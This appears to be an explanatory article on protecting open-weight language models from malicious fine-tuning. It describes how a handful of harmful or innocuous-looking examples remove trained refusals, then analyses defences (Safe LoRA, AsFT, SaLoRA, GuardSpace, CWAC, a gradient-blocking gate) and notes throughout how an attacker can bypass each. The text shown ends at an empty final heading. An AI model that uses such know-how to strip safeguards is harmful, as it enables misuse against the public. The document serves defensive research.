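# Protecting open-weight models against malicious fine-tuning through constraints on their parameters

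## Open weights, fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models are examples. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. This safeguard is contained in the published parameters, which anyone can train further. Malicious fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model comply with harmful requests while keeping it capable.

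The problem grows as models become more capable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that leading developers of closed models have warned that their systems may be crossing thresholds of dangerous capability, while the best open-weight models trail them by only several months. Because published weights cannot be recalled, researchers have proposed several families of defence that act on the parameters, either by limiting which changes later training can make or by preparing the weights so that harmful training stalls or ruins the model.

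### Weights, gradients and refusals

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. An eight-billion-parameter model is a file of eight billion numbers plus the code to run it.

Training sets the numbers. Given a prompt and a wanted answer, the model assigns the answer a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability: close to zero when the answer is likely, large when it is not. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way,

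θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. Then it repeats with the next batch of examples.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from a finished model and run on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ that minimises

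Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions), u the user's message and a the wanted answer. Developers put refusals in this way, with harmful requests as u and refusals as a. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on what the answers contain, so it works equally well with compliant answers in place of the refusals.

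Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and has since become a standard tool. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, using W + BA in place of W. For a d by k matrix W, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the released model. The number of trainable values falls from dk to r(d + k), as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) sets out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it falls from nearly 17 million to 65,536.

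Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288, so a useful change in behaviour can take only a few of the many directions available. After training, the user can add the update BA to the original weights W, which gives an ordinary model of the same size and speed.

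### The attacks of 2023

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove most of a model's trained refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could pay to fine-tune, on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the most harmful rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20. For Llama it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five gradient steps, and training on fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. *Shadow Alignment* (2023) reports similar results on eight models from five organisations, using 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). Those models still answered ordinary questions properly.

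The training data did not have to look harmful. In another test by Qi and colleagues, ten examples with no toxic content, written to train plain obedience, raised the harmfulness rate to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. None of the moderation filters they tried flagged the data. One pass over Alpaca, a common dataset of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama, a much weaker but unintended effect. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) again found in their own tests, this time in newer models, that purely benign samples can compromise the safety training of instruction-tuned models.

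*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports experiments on Llama-2-7B that partly explain how fine-tuning removes safeguards. As the share of harmful training data grew, the loss on the model's original refusals rose, meaning that the model was losing them. Training on harmful answers also lowered the loss on harmful answers outside the training set, which would not happen if the model had merely memorised its examples. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". This is consistent with the results, though five gradient steps are better evidence of how easily refusals are lost than of where in the weights they were.

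### Who controls the training after release

In a fine-tuning service, users supply the data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. An attacker therefore has few choices. In the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only other setting a customer could change was the number of epochs (passes through the data). The provider can filter the data, mix in examples of refusals, change the training algorithm and test the resulting model before serving it to anyone.

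In a fully open release, the attacker picks the data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, *A Few Steps Further*, 2026). *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) adds the model's architecture and how it runs to this list. A defence that is a step in the training code doesn't work here, because the attacker writes that code.

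A partially protected release lies between the two: most weights can be trained, but a small safety component is assumed to stay fixed. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define this setting in *Gradient Immunity* and suggest that the provider might keep the component fixed by freezing it, encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring computation. The attacker still controls the data, optimiser and training pipeline for everything else. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, arguing that these require substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Their experiments also consider only a small-scale attacker, with one 80-gigabyte GPU and about a hundred harmful examples.

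That exclusion matters a great deal because freezing alone is a setting in the training software, and anyone who has the file can change that setting. The protection therefore depends on how hard the component is to remove, and a defender has to establish that separately from how well the component works while it is in place.

When model weights are released openly rather than kept behind a fine-tuning service, the defender can act only once. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the defender commits to a defence before release, then the attacker inspects the weights and decides how long to train. Longer defensive training does not guarantee protection, because the attacker always makes that decision afterwards. Attackers can also make as many private attempts as they like and keep the best one. To imitate this, Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials with different settings for each pairing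 of an attack and a model in their main experiments.

A defender can take advantage of the attacker's limited resources. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes an attacker who lacks the resources to train a language model from scratch, since one who could would have little need for the released model. It defines two levels of resistance. Under strong resistance, no number of training steps takes the model past a set threshold of harmfulness. Resistance is weak if the model can pass that threshold, but only with more steps than the attacker's training budget allows. Weak resistance therefore depends on a guess about that budget (the data, steps and computing available), and cheaper hardware or a better attack can make the guess wrong after the weights are released.

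### What counts as a successful attack

An attack succeeds only if the model becomes harmful and stays capable. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang and colleagues define this strictly. After the attack, the model must give a harmful answer to every request in the attacker's set that it did not answer harmfully before, and its scores on harmless benchmarks must not fall.

An attack must also leave the model capable enough to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings purely to maximise harmfulness, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B produced a model that was graded as harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model is of doubtful use to anyone planning harm, so their main comparison includes only attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value.

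A defence can succeed by denying the attacker either condition, but it must also meet other requirements. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires that the defended model perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks, and that the protection hold against harmful data the defender never saw. Optionally, the model should also still learn harmless tasks at the normal speed. Without this property, honest users would also have a reason to remove the defence.

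Researchers track all this with a handful of measures, none of which is adequate alone.

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as harmful. *Antibody* (2026), for instance, uses 699 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. A flagged answer looks harmful but would not necessarily help anyone do harm.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies. The test for compliance varies between papers. The survey by Huang and colleagues found that some papers used a search for stock refusal phrases, some a grade from GPT-4 and some a classifier, all to measure the same property under different names. Rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

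Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to measure usefulness instead. Their evaluator, itself a language model, scores each answer as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

with "refused" equal to 0 or 1 and the other two terms scaled between 0 and 1. Against human ratings of 1,361 answers, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's moderation filter erred the other way, by 0.16, and the StrongREJECT rubric was off by only 0.01 on average.

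The benchmark has limitations. The team chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can give expert help with something truly dangerous. The formula also has no term for correctness, so a specific, convincing falsehood could score well. A mean of 0.5 might come from a model that half-answers every request or from one that fully answers half of them.

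Accuracy on capability tests is a rough measure of the attacker's second condition. A multiple-choice exam may not test the skill that a given misuse requires, and formatting can distort the score. Hossain and colleagues examined a defended Llama model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro and failed to give an answer letter in 22% of its replies. A more lenient grader raised the score to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other defended models scored, so most of the loss was not due to formatting. The better papers now report several measures. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives the harmful score, four capability tests and the defended model's accuracy after harmless fine-tuning.

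### Subspaces, null spaces and projectors

Several of the defences use some basic linear algebra. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. For example, a line through the origin is a subspace of a plane. LoRA with rank r restricts the change in a weight matrix to combinations of r directions, which are learned during training.

In a layer that takes in two numbers, two harmful prompts might arrive as (3, 0) and (5, 0). If a training update adds (2, 3) to one row of the layer's weights, that row's output shifts by 2×3 + 3×0 = 6 for the first prompt and by 10 for the second. A refusal that relied on the old output may no longer work.

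The two inputs form the rows of a matrix H. The null space of H is the set of directions p for which Hp = 0, so a change confined to them has no effect on these inputs. In this example, the null space is the vertical axis. A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. The projector onto the vertical axis turns (2, 3) into (0, 3). In the sketch, H marks the harmful inputs, U the proposed update and K the part kept.

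```
   second number
   ^
 3 K . . . . . U
   |
 2 |
   |
 1 |
   |
 0 +-----+-----+-----H-----+-----H--->  first number
   0     1     2     3     4     5
```

After projection, the outputs for both harmful prompts do not change. The output for a harmless input such as (1, 2) still changes, by 6 instead of 8, so the layer can still learn from it.

Real layers take in thousands of numbers, and the relevant directions do not line up with the axes. Singular value decomposition finds these directions. It writes any matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values, and the input directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one, the projector onto the space they span is V times its transpose,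 VVᵀ.

The singular values of the H above are about 5.8 and 0. If slight noise changes the inputs to (3, 0.1) and (5, −0.1), the singular values become about 5.8 and 0.14. Strictly speaking, the null space now contains only the origin, so someone has to choose a cutoff below which singular values count as zero. A higher cutoff leaves more room for learning but also lets updates change the refusals more. A provider that runs the training can multiply every update by the projector, but someone training a downloaded copy can leave out that line of code.

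## Confining fine-tuning to a subspace that leaves refusals unchanged

Harmful fine-tuning works by changing weights, so a provider can try to block the changes that affect refusals and allow the rest. The advantage over filtering the training data is that this limit applies to every example, including the innocent-looking ones that Qi and colleagues used to remove refusals. It should also restrict honest users very little. The input to a layer of a seven-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 dimensions, and LoRA training often uses only 8 or 16 directions, so a provider could reserve hundreds of directions for refusals and leave thousands for learning. At best, the provider can prove that a layer's output on chosen harmful prompts will stay the same whatever the user's data contain.

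Researchers have looked for the directions to protect by comparing a model's weights before and after safety training, and by examining its activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model reads a prompt.

### The difference between aligned and unaligned weights

Developers of open-weight models often publish a base model, which only continues text, alongside a chat model, which they have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract one from the other in each layer,

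V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

and treat V as a record of what alignment changed. After ordinary LoRA training has finished, they project each layer's update onto the directions that V spans and measure how similar the projected update is to the original one. Low similarity means that much of the update pointed elsewhere, and in those layers they use the projected version instead. The method needs no harmful data and no extra training.

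The exact projector is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. When V is square, as it is for the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapt in Llama-2, the inverse exists only if V has full rank, and then the product is the identity matrix, which removes nothing. Their main results use a faster substitute, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This isn't a projector, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. It also rescales the update by different amounts in different directions.

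Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 purely harmful examples. The attack success rate, which they measured by searching for refusal phrases, rose from 3.0% to 95.8%. When they applied Safe LoRA to every adapted layer, the rate returned to 3.0%. The model then scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the original model. The projection would also produce these results if it removed nearly the whole update, which loses nothing useful when all the data are harmful.

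A more informative test mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. In Llama-2, projecting seven layers, or 11% of those adapted, cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summarisation score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its adapted layers, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. The provider therefore has to find a suitable setting for each model.

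Correcting an update after training can also remove things the user wanted the model to learn. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, therefore apply the constraint during training, as a penalty added to the loss:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖.

Here C projects onto the alignment direction (again the aligned weights minus the unaligned weights), I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still move the weights off that direction if doing so lowers the task loss enough.

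The argument for the penalty is that safety occupies a "narrow safety basin". Yang and colleagues could move Llama-2's weights 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning before safety failed. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

These measurements show that harmful training moves the weights in a sensitive direction, but they are weaker evidence that safety depends on staying close to the alignment direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any update is nearly perpendicular to a given line, including an update that teaches something useful. If the alignment direction is such a line, a penalty on movement perpendicular to it falls on nearly the whole update and limits how far the weights move overall. As a check, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, and harmful scores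 stayed high. That result would also be expected if the original penalty worked by limiting overall movement, since a penalty on one line leaves the weights free to move in nearly every other direction. Ponkshe (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, disputes the underlying picture, arguing that safety is entangled with the parts of a model that do general learning.

Safe LoRA and AsFT normally need the base model. When it is unavailable, Yang and colleagues estimate a harmful direction by training on harmful data, then steer fine-tuning away from it. In tests on sorting news stories by topic, the average harmful score was 9.0% with this method, 3.2% with the standard version and 14.8% with no defence.

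### Protecting a layer's outputs

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the activations inside Llama-2-7B-Chat. After the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the same classifiers lost more than ten points of accuracy in each layer. Fine-tuning had changed the internal patterns that refusals seem to depend on.

To keep those patterns in place, Li and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals through the original model and record each layer's outputs. They take the 32 strongest directions in those outputs as the columns of a matrix U. During training, the layer computes

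W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx,

where BA is the LoRA update and W′ is the original weight matrix, adjusted so that training starts from the original model. The update can still respond to a harmful prompt, but it can't push the layer's output along any of the 32 protected directions.

One pass of fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score from 0% to 23.7% with plain LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. Li and colleagues built SaLoRA's protection from 70% of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and tested it on the remaining 30%, so the test prompts closely resembled those used to build it.

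Later tests by other teams went less well. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained two newer, smaller models on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of them unsafe. With plain LoRA, the attack success rate was 60.6% on Llama-3.2-3B and 48.9% on Gemma-3-4B. Safe LoRA reduced the rate to 4.0% on Gemma but didn't help on Llama, where it was 62.1%. SaLoRA reduced the rate to 40.6% on Llama but didn't help on Gemma, where it was 54.6%.

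Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' own method shrinks the parts of an update that lie outside the alignment subspace instead of deleting them, and it brought the rate below 2% on both models. They left the rival methods at their default settings, which may have disadvantaged those methods. Still, a provider who relied on those defaults would have had no protection on one model or the other.

### Deriving the null-space projector

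SaLoRA restricts the directions in which an update can change a layer's output. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which works on the input side, so that the update adds nothing to the output when the input is a recorded harmful activation. The derivation takes five steps, which Zhang and colleagues repeat for each layer they adapt.

**Recording the activations.** They run harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and record what enters the layer. Each token (a word or piece of a word) adds one column to a matrix X, which has a row for each of the layer's inputs. They then compute

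C = XXᵀ,

an unnormalised covariance matrix. For any direction q of length one, qᵀCq is the sum of the squared components of the recorded activations along q. It is large for directions that harmful prompts use heavily and zero for directions they never use.

**Splitting the weights.** Multiplying the weight matrix W by C magnifies the parts of the layer that respond to harmful prompts. Singular value decomposition then sorts those parts by strength:

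WC = UΣVᵀ, and therefore W = UΣVᵀC⁻¹.

(U and V are now the rotations in this decomposition, not the matrices of the earlier methods.) Zhang and colleagues treat the components with large singular values as relevant to safety and freeze them. They use the 128 components with the smallest singular values as starting values for the LoRA matrices,

B = U_r√Σ_r and A = √Σ_r V_rᵀC⁻¹,

where the subscript r marks those last components. Ordinary LoRA starts from BA = 0, whereas this version starts from a piece of the original weights. If C has no inverse, they add a small amount to its diagonal until it has one.

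**Building the projector.** They decompose C as QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are its eigenvectors (perpendicular directions that C only stretches) and Λ holds the eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching. They put the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero into a smaller matrix Q̂ and set

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ.

For each of these eigenvectors q, Cq = 0, so

0 = qᵀCq = qᵀXXᵀq = ‖Xᵀq‖².

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so each q is perpendicular to every recorded activation, and PX = 0.

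The method replaces the frozen weights W with W′ = W − BAP, and the layer uses W′ + BAP. Before training, the two BAP terms cancel and leave W, so the model behaves exactly as it did.

**Training.** Only B and A change. Whatever values B\* and A\* they end up with,

(W′ + B\*A\*P)X = W′X + B\*A\*(PX) = W′X.

By the same reasoning, W′X = WX − BAPX = WX, which is the original output.

The result doesn't depend on the training data, the number of steps or the learning rate. It also holds for the whole network, because if the first layer's outputs on the recorded prompts stay the same, the next layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on to the last layer. This requires an exact projector on every layer that the training changes.

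### An example with three inputs

Suppose that a layer takes in three numbers and that the one recorded harmful activation is x = (1, 1, 0). The matrix C = xxᵀ has eigenvalues 2, 0 and 0, and the projector is

```
                    [ 0.5  -0.5   0 ]
P = I - xxᵀ/2   =   [-0.5   0.5   0 ]
                    [ 0     0     1 ]
```

Without the projector, training would add u = (2, 0, 1) to one row of the weights, which would shift the row's output for x by 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 2. With the projector, training instead adds uP = (1, −1, 1), which shifts the output by 1×1 + (−1)×1 + 1×0 = 0.

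A harmful prompt that nobody recorded might produce the activation (1, 0, 1). The original update would have shifted its output by 3, and the projected update still shifts it by 2. If the defender also records this activation, only one direction is perpendicular to both harmful activations, and the projected update shrinks to (1/3, −1/3, −1/3).

| Input | Shift with no projector | Shift with one activation recorded | Shift with both recorded |
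|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful, (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless, (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The wider protection greatly reduces what the layer can learn about the harmless input. A third independent harmful activation would leave no direction free, so the projector would cancel every update.

### Results with harmful data in the mix

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which 900 came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems, and 100 were harmful.

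| Training method | Harmful score (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Plain LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0 | 23.6 |
| AsFT | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |
| GuardSpace, projector only (LoRA matrices start from zero) | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0 | 28.6 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the projector. With the special starting values alone, the harmful score is almost as high as with plain LoRA. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because GuardSpace trained 128 directions per layer, while the plain LoRA runs trained 8.

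Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of this comparison after their attempt to reproduce it did worse than all the other defences in their set-up.

As the share of harmful examples rose from 0% to 20%, the harmful score with GuardSpace stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with no upward trend, as the derivation predicts. The score rose from 2.4% to 20.8% with AsFT, from 8.8% to 40.8% with Safe LoRA, and from 8.8% to 60.0% with plain LoRA. Plain LoRA's score dipped to 34.0% when 15% of the data were harmful, so individual runs can evidently differ a good deal, and small gaps between methods mean little. The gap between GuardSpace and the other methods is too large and consistent to be explained by this variation. With 10% harmful data, GuardSpace also reduced the score on other models, from 30.0% to 3.2% on Qwen-2-7B and from 50.0% to 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B.

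### How far the guarantee reaches

The equation (W′ + B\*A\*P)X = W′X applies to the activations in X. The test prompts were new to the model, so the equation doesn't guarantee the low scores measured on them. Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to generalise if the recorded prompts cover enough kinds of malicious request.

Projectors built from three different public prompt collections, and from a mixture of them, all gave lower harmful scores than AsFT. The number of prompts mattered more than their source. With more than about 220 prompts, the harmful score settled at 4% to 6%. With 120, it was 24.8% on new prompts, even though the projector satisfied the same equation for the prompts it was built from.

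Even for a recorded prompt, the guarantee covers only the probabilities for the first token of the answer if X contains activations from the prompt alone. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token produces new activations, so fine-tuning can still change the probabilities for later tokens. In practice, an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. SaLoRA records the refusals along with the prompts, and doing the same here would be sensible.

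A bigger difficulty is the size of the null space, which loses one direction for every independent activation in X. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore has no exact null space left after 4,096 independent tokens. The main results use 520 prompts, which would supply that many at only eight tokens each. Yet the model clearly learned some mathematics, so the projector must have left some directions available for fine-tuning.

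The likely explanation is that the software treats very small eigenvalues as zero. Zhang and colleagues write that they keep eigenvectors whose eigenvalues "are zero" and give no numerical cutoff. However, a diagram in the conference version (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the kept eigenvalues "≈ 0". With a cutoff, PX is small instead of zero, so the invariance is only approximate.

Unlike the exact guarantee, an approximate guarantee depends on the size of the update. In the noisy two-input example of the previous section, one harmful prompt was represented as (3, 0.1), and the smaller singular value was 0.14. If the defender treats that value as zero and allows updates in the corresponding direction, an update of length 3 shifts the output for that prompt by about 0.35, and an update of length 30 shifts it by about 3.5. Enough training in an allowed direction could in principle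 undo a refusal.

In these tests, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable as they added prompts, so a few hundred short requests evidently leave enough useful directions for fine-tuning. A provider who also wanted to cover other languages, long conversations and technical subjects would need a far more varied set of prompts, which would use up some directions that harmless users also need.

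### Adding a constraint on activations

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, work openly with an approximate null space, keeping all eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a chosen threshold. They argue that limiting the weights is not enough. If h₀ is what originally entered a layer and W₀ its original weights, then fine-tuning changes the product Wh by roughly

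W₀Δh + ΔWh₀.

A projector can make the second term zero, but the first remains if changes elsewhere in the network have altered the layer's input by Δh. This is a problem for their own set-up, which trains all the weights but applies the projector to only one matrix in each protected layer. GuardSpace with exact projectors would keep Δh at zero for recorded prompts, but with approximate projectors small changes could add up from layer to layer.

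The coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) method adds a penalty during fine-tuning that grows as 100 features connected with refusing move away from their original values on a set of harmful prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features, picks out these 100 features.

After fine-tuning on harmless data for three tasks, the average harmful score of Llama-2-7B was 52.5% with no defence and 10.8% with CWAC. On Gemma-2-9B the scores were 42.2% and 10.1%. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, increasing the share of harmful data from 5% to 50% raised the score with CWAC from 10.5% to 30.8%. Increasing the learning rate across the range they describe also raised the score with CWAC, from 35% to 68%. AsFT did worse, with its score rising from 47% to 82%.

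These increases are consistent with an approximate null space, in which larger updates leak more. The optimiser may also cause leakage. Peng and colleagues project the gradient and then train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately and can move the overall update out of the permitted subspace. GuardSpace avoids this by building P into the layer's calculation.

The case for coupling the two constraints is weaker than Peng and colleagues suggest. They found that adding the activation penalty to the projector lowered the average harmful score from 17.1% to 10.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 17.0% to 10.1% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it from 19.3% to 23.8% on Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-7B they report a drop from 17.8% to 12.8%, but the three task scores they give for the projector alone average 14.5%, so the drop is less than two points if that average is used. The projector seems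 to provide most of the benefit here too, and the activation penalty helps on some models.

### Who applies the constraint

All of these methods suit a fine-tuning service, where the provider can insert P, fix λ or correct the finished update before serving the model. The extra computing time is modest. Peng and colleagues needed 18 minutes to compute their projectors for Llama-2-7B and about 6.5 hours to train the autoencoder. Both steps are needed only once per model, and each fine-tuning run then took less than 10% longer. SaLoRA added about seven minutes of preparation to a three-hour run.

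A provider can also keep its harmful prompts and projectors private, which may matter because Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works might adapt to it. The experiments above used ordinary harmful examples, so they provide little evidence about how the defense would perform against a customer who designs data to exploit gaps in the projector's coverage. The provider would have to look for such gaps itself and test each fine-tuned model before serving it.

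These constraints give no protection against a malicious user in an open release. Before training, W′ + BAP = W, so a model published in GuardSpace form is the original model written as a sum, and its weights are no harder to fine-tune than the original weights. The protection depends entirely on keeping the projector P in place during training, and an attacker who runs the training has no reason to keep it. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat give an idea of the effect of removing P, since the harmful score without it was 52.0%, close to the 56.0% of plain LoRA.

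An attacker can avoid the other methods too, by training without AsFT's penalty or by not applying Safe LoRA's correction after training. A better choice of subspace wouldn't help, because the attacker can ignore any subspace. If a service does the training but hands over the finished weights, the customer can still train them again without the constraint.

Peng and colleagues list CWAC's need for access to weights and activations as a limitation, and conclude that it applies only to open-source models. But a company that runs a closed model also has this access, and it can ensure that customers' training uses the projector.

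Honest users of open models can still benefit from applying the projector. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on harmless data may want to keep its refusals, which ordinary training can erode by accident, as the Alpaca results show. To restrict users who wouldn't apply the projector, the constraint would have to be part of the released model and hard to remove. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang and colleagues also criticise defences that depend on the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, and propose a gate inside the network that blocks harmful gradients.

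## Building a null-space gate into the released model

In *Gradient Immunity*, published in August 2026, Huang and colleagues describe a gate made of two fixed components. They call it a Unidirectional Safety Gate and compare it to a diode. Activations pass forwards through it as usual, but gradients from harmful examples do not pass back.

The idea relies on how software computes gradients. The software starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn (the chain rule). If one layer's derivative is zero for some example, the layers before it learn nothing from that example.

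### The cubic layer

Let h be a hidden state, the row of numbers that represents one token at some point in the network. Huang and colleagues run harmful questions and answers through the original model, collect the hidden states, and build the projector onto their null space, W = VVᵀ, where the columns of V span that null space. GuardSpace applies such a projector to the weight update. Here it goes into a new layer, which computes

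O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h.

The part in brackets is a single number, s, so the layer keeps the direction of h and changes only its length. Because W is a projector, s equals ‖hW‖², the squared length of the part of h that lies in the null space. For a recorded harmful state, s is zero.

If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the product rule gives the gradient with respect to its input, with one term for each place where h appears in the formula:

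∂L/∂h = (Ghᵀ)hWᵀ + (hGᵀ)hW + (hWᵀhᵀ)G.

Every term contains hW or hWᵀ, which are equal because W is symmetric, so the whole gradient is zero when hW = 0, whatever G is. The gradient of a linear layer, O(h) = hW, would instead be GWᵀ, which doesn't depend on h, so the layer would treat harmful and harmless examples alike.

### Restoring the forward pass

On its own, the cubic layer would ruin the model, because the rest of the network expects h and receives sh. Huang and colleagues therefore follow it with an inverse adapter, which takes the output y = sh and computes

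h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3).

This works because yWyᵀ = s²(hWhᵀ) = s³, and s³ to the power −1/3 is 1/s. Neither component has any trainable parameters.

In two dimensions, let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1. The harmful states then lie along the first axis, and the null space is the second axis.

| Hidden state h | s | After the cubic layer | After the inverse adapter |
|---|---:|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 4 | (0, 8) | (0, 2) |
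| (3, 0.1) | 0.01 | (0.03, 0.001) | (3, 0.1) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | undefined |

The cubic layer sends every point on the first axis, including (3, 0) and (5, 0), to the origin, so the adapter can't recover the original point from the output. A harmful prompt that meets the condition for exact blocking would leave the model without the information it needs to compute any answer, even a refusal.

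### What stops the gradient

The state (3, 0.1) is nearly harmful, and the cubic layer shrinks it greatly, but the adapter restores it and all nearby states exactly. Near this state, the cubic layer and the adapter together return their input, so their combined derivative is the identity matrix and gradients pass through the pair unchanged. For example, if the gradient (1, 0) arrives from the rest of the network, the adapter turns it into (100, −2000) on the way back, and the cubic layer then turns it into (1, 0) again.

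Under the ordinary chain rule, the two components together block no gradients wherever the inverse exists, and the forward pass fails wherever it doesn't. A better adapter wouldn't help, because any component that reproduces its input perfectly also passes gradients back unchanged.

The exact case doesn't arise in the main experiments, because Huang and colleagues built each gate from 100 harmful examples and the exact null space vanished after 13 to 91, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore used an approximate null space, so that hW is small but not zero. In an appendix they write that strict zeros are "practically absent", so the inverse applies to essentially every sample. Consistent with this, the restored hidden states on 500 harmless samples were within 0.3% of the originals, and the most likely next token was always the same. This is good evidence that the forward pass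 is preserved, and also evidence that gradients would pass through the gate by the chain rule.

What actually blocks them is an explicit rule in the backward pass, which another appendix sets out. For each example the software computes

r(h) = ‖hW‖/‖h‖,

the share of the hidden state's length that lies in the chosen subspace. If r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the software replaces the gradient with zero. Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone.

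Huang and colleagues present this rule as a practical approximation to exact blocking, needed partly because tiny leftover gradients "can still be amplified during backpropagation". The inverse adapter amplifies them this way. They also write that the cubic layer produces all the blocking, but this doesn't follow from their equations. A model with W and the threshold rule, but without the cubic layer or the adapter, would give the same answers and block the same examples.

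The gate therefore combines a detector of harmful activations with an instruction to discard their gradients. The detector may be useful, but the instruction is part of the training software, so an attacker can omit it as easily as the projectors of the previous section unless something else keeps it in place.

### Results with the gate in place

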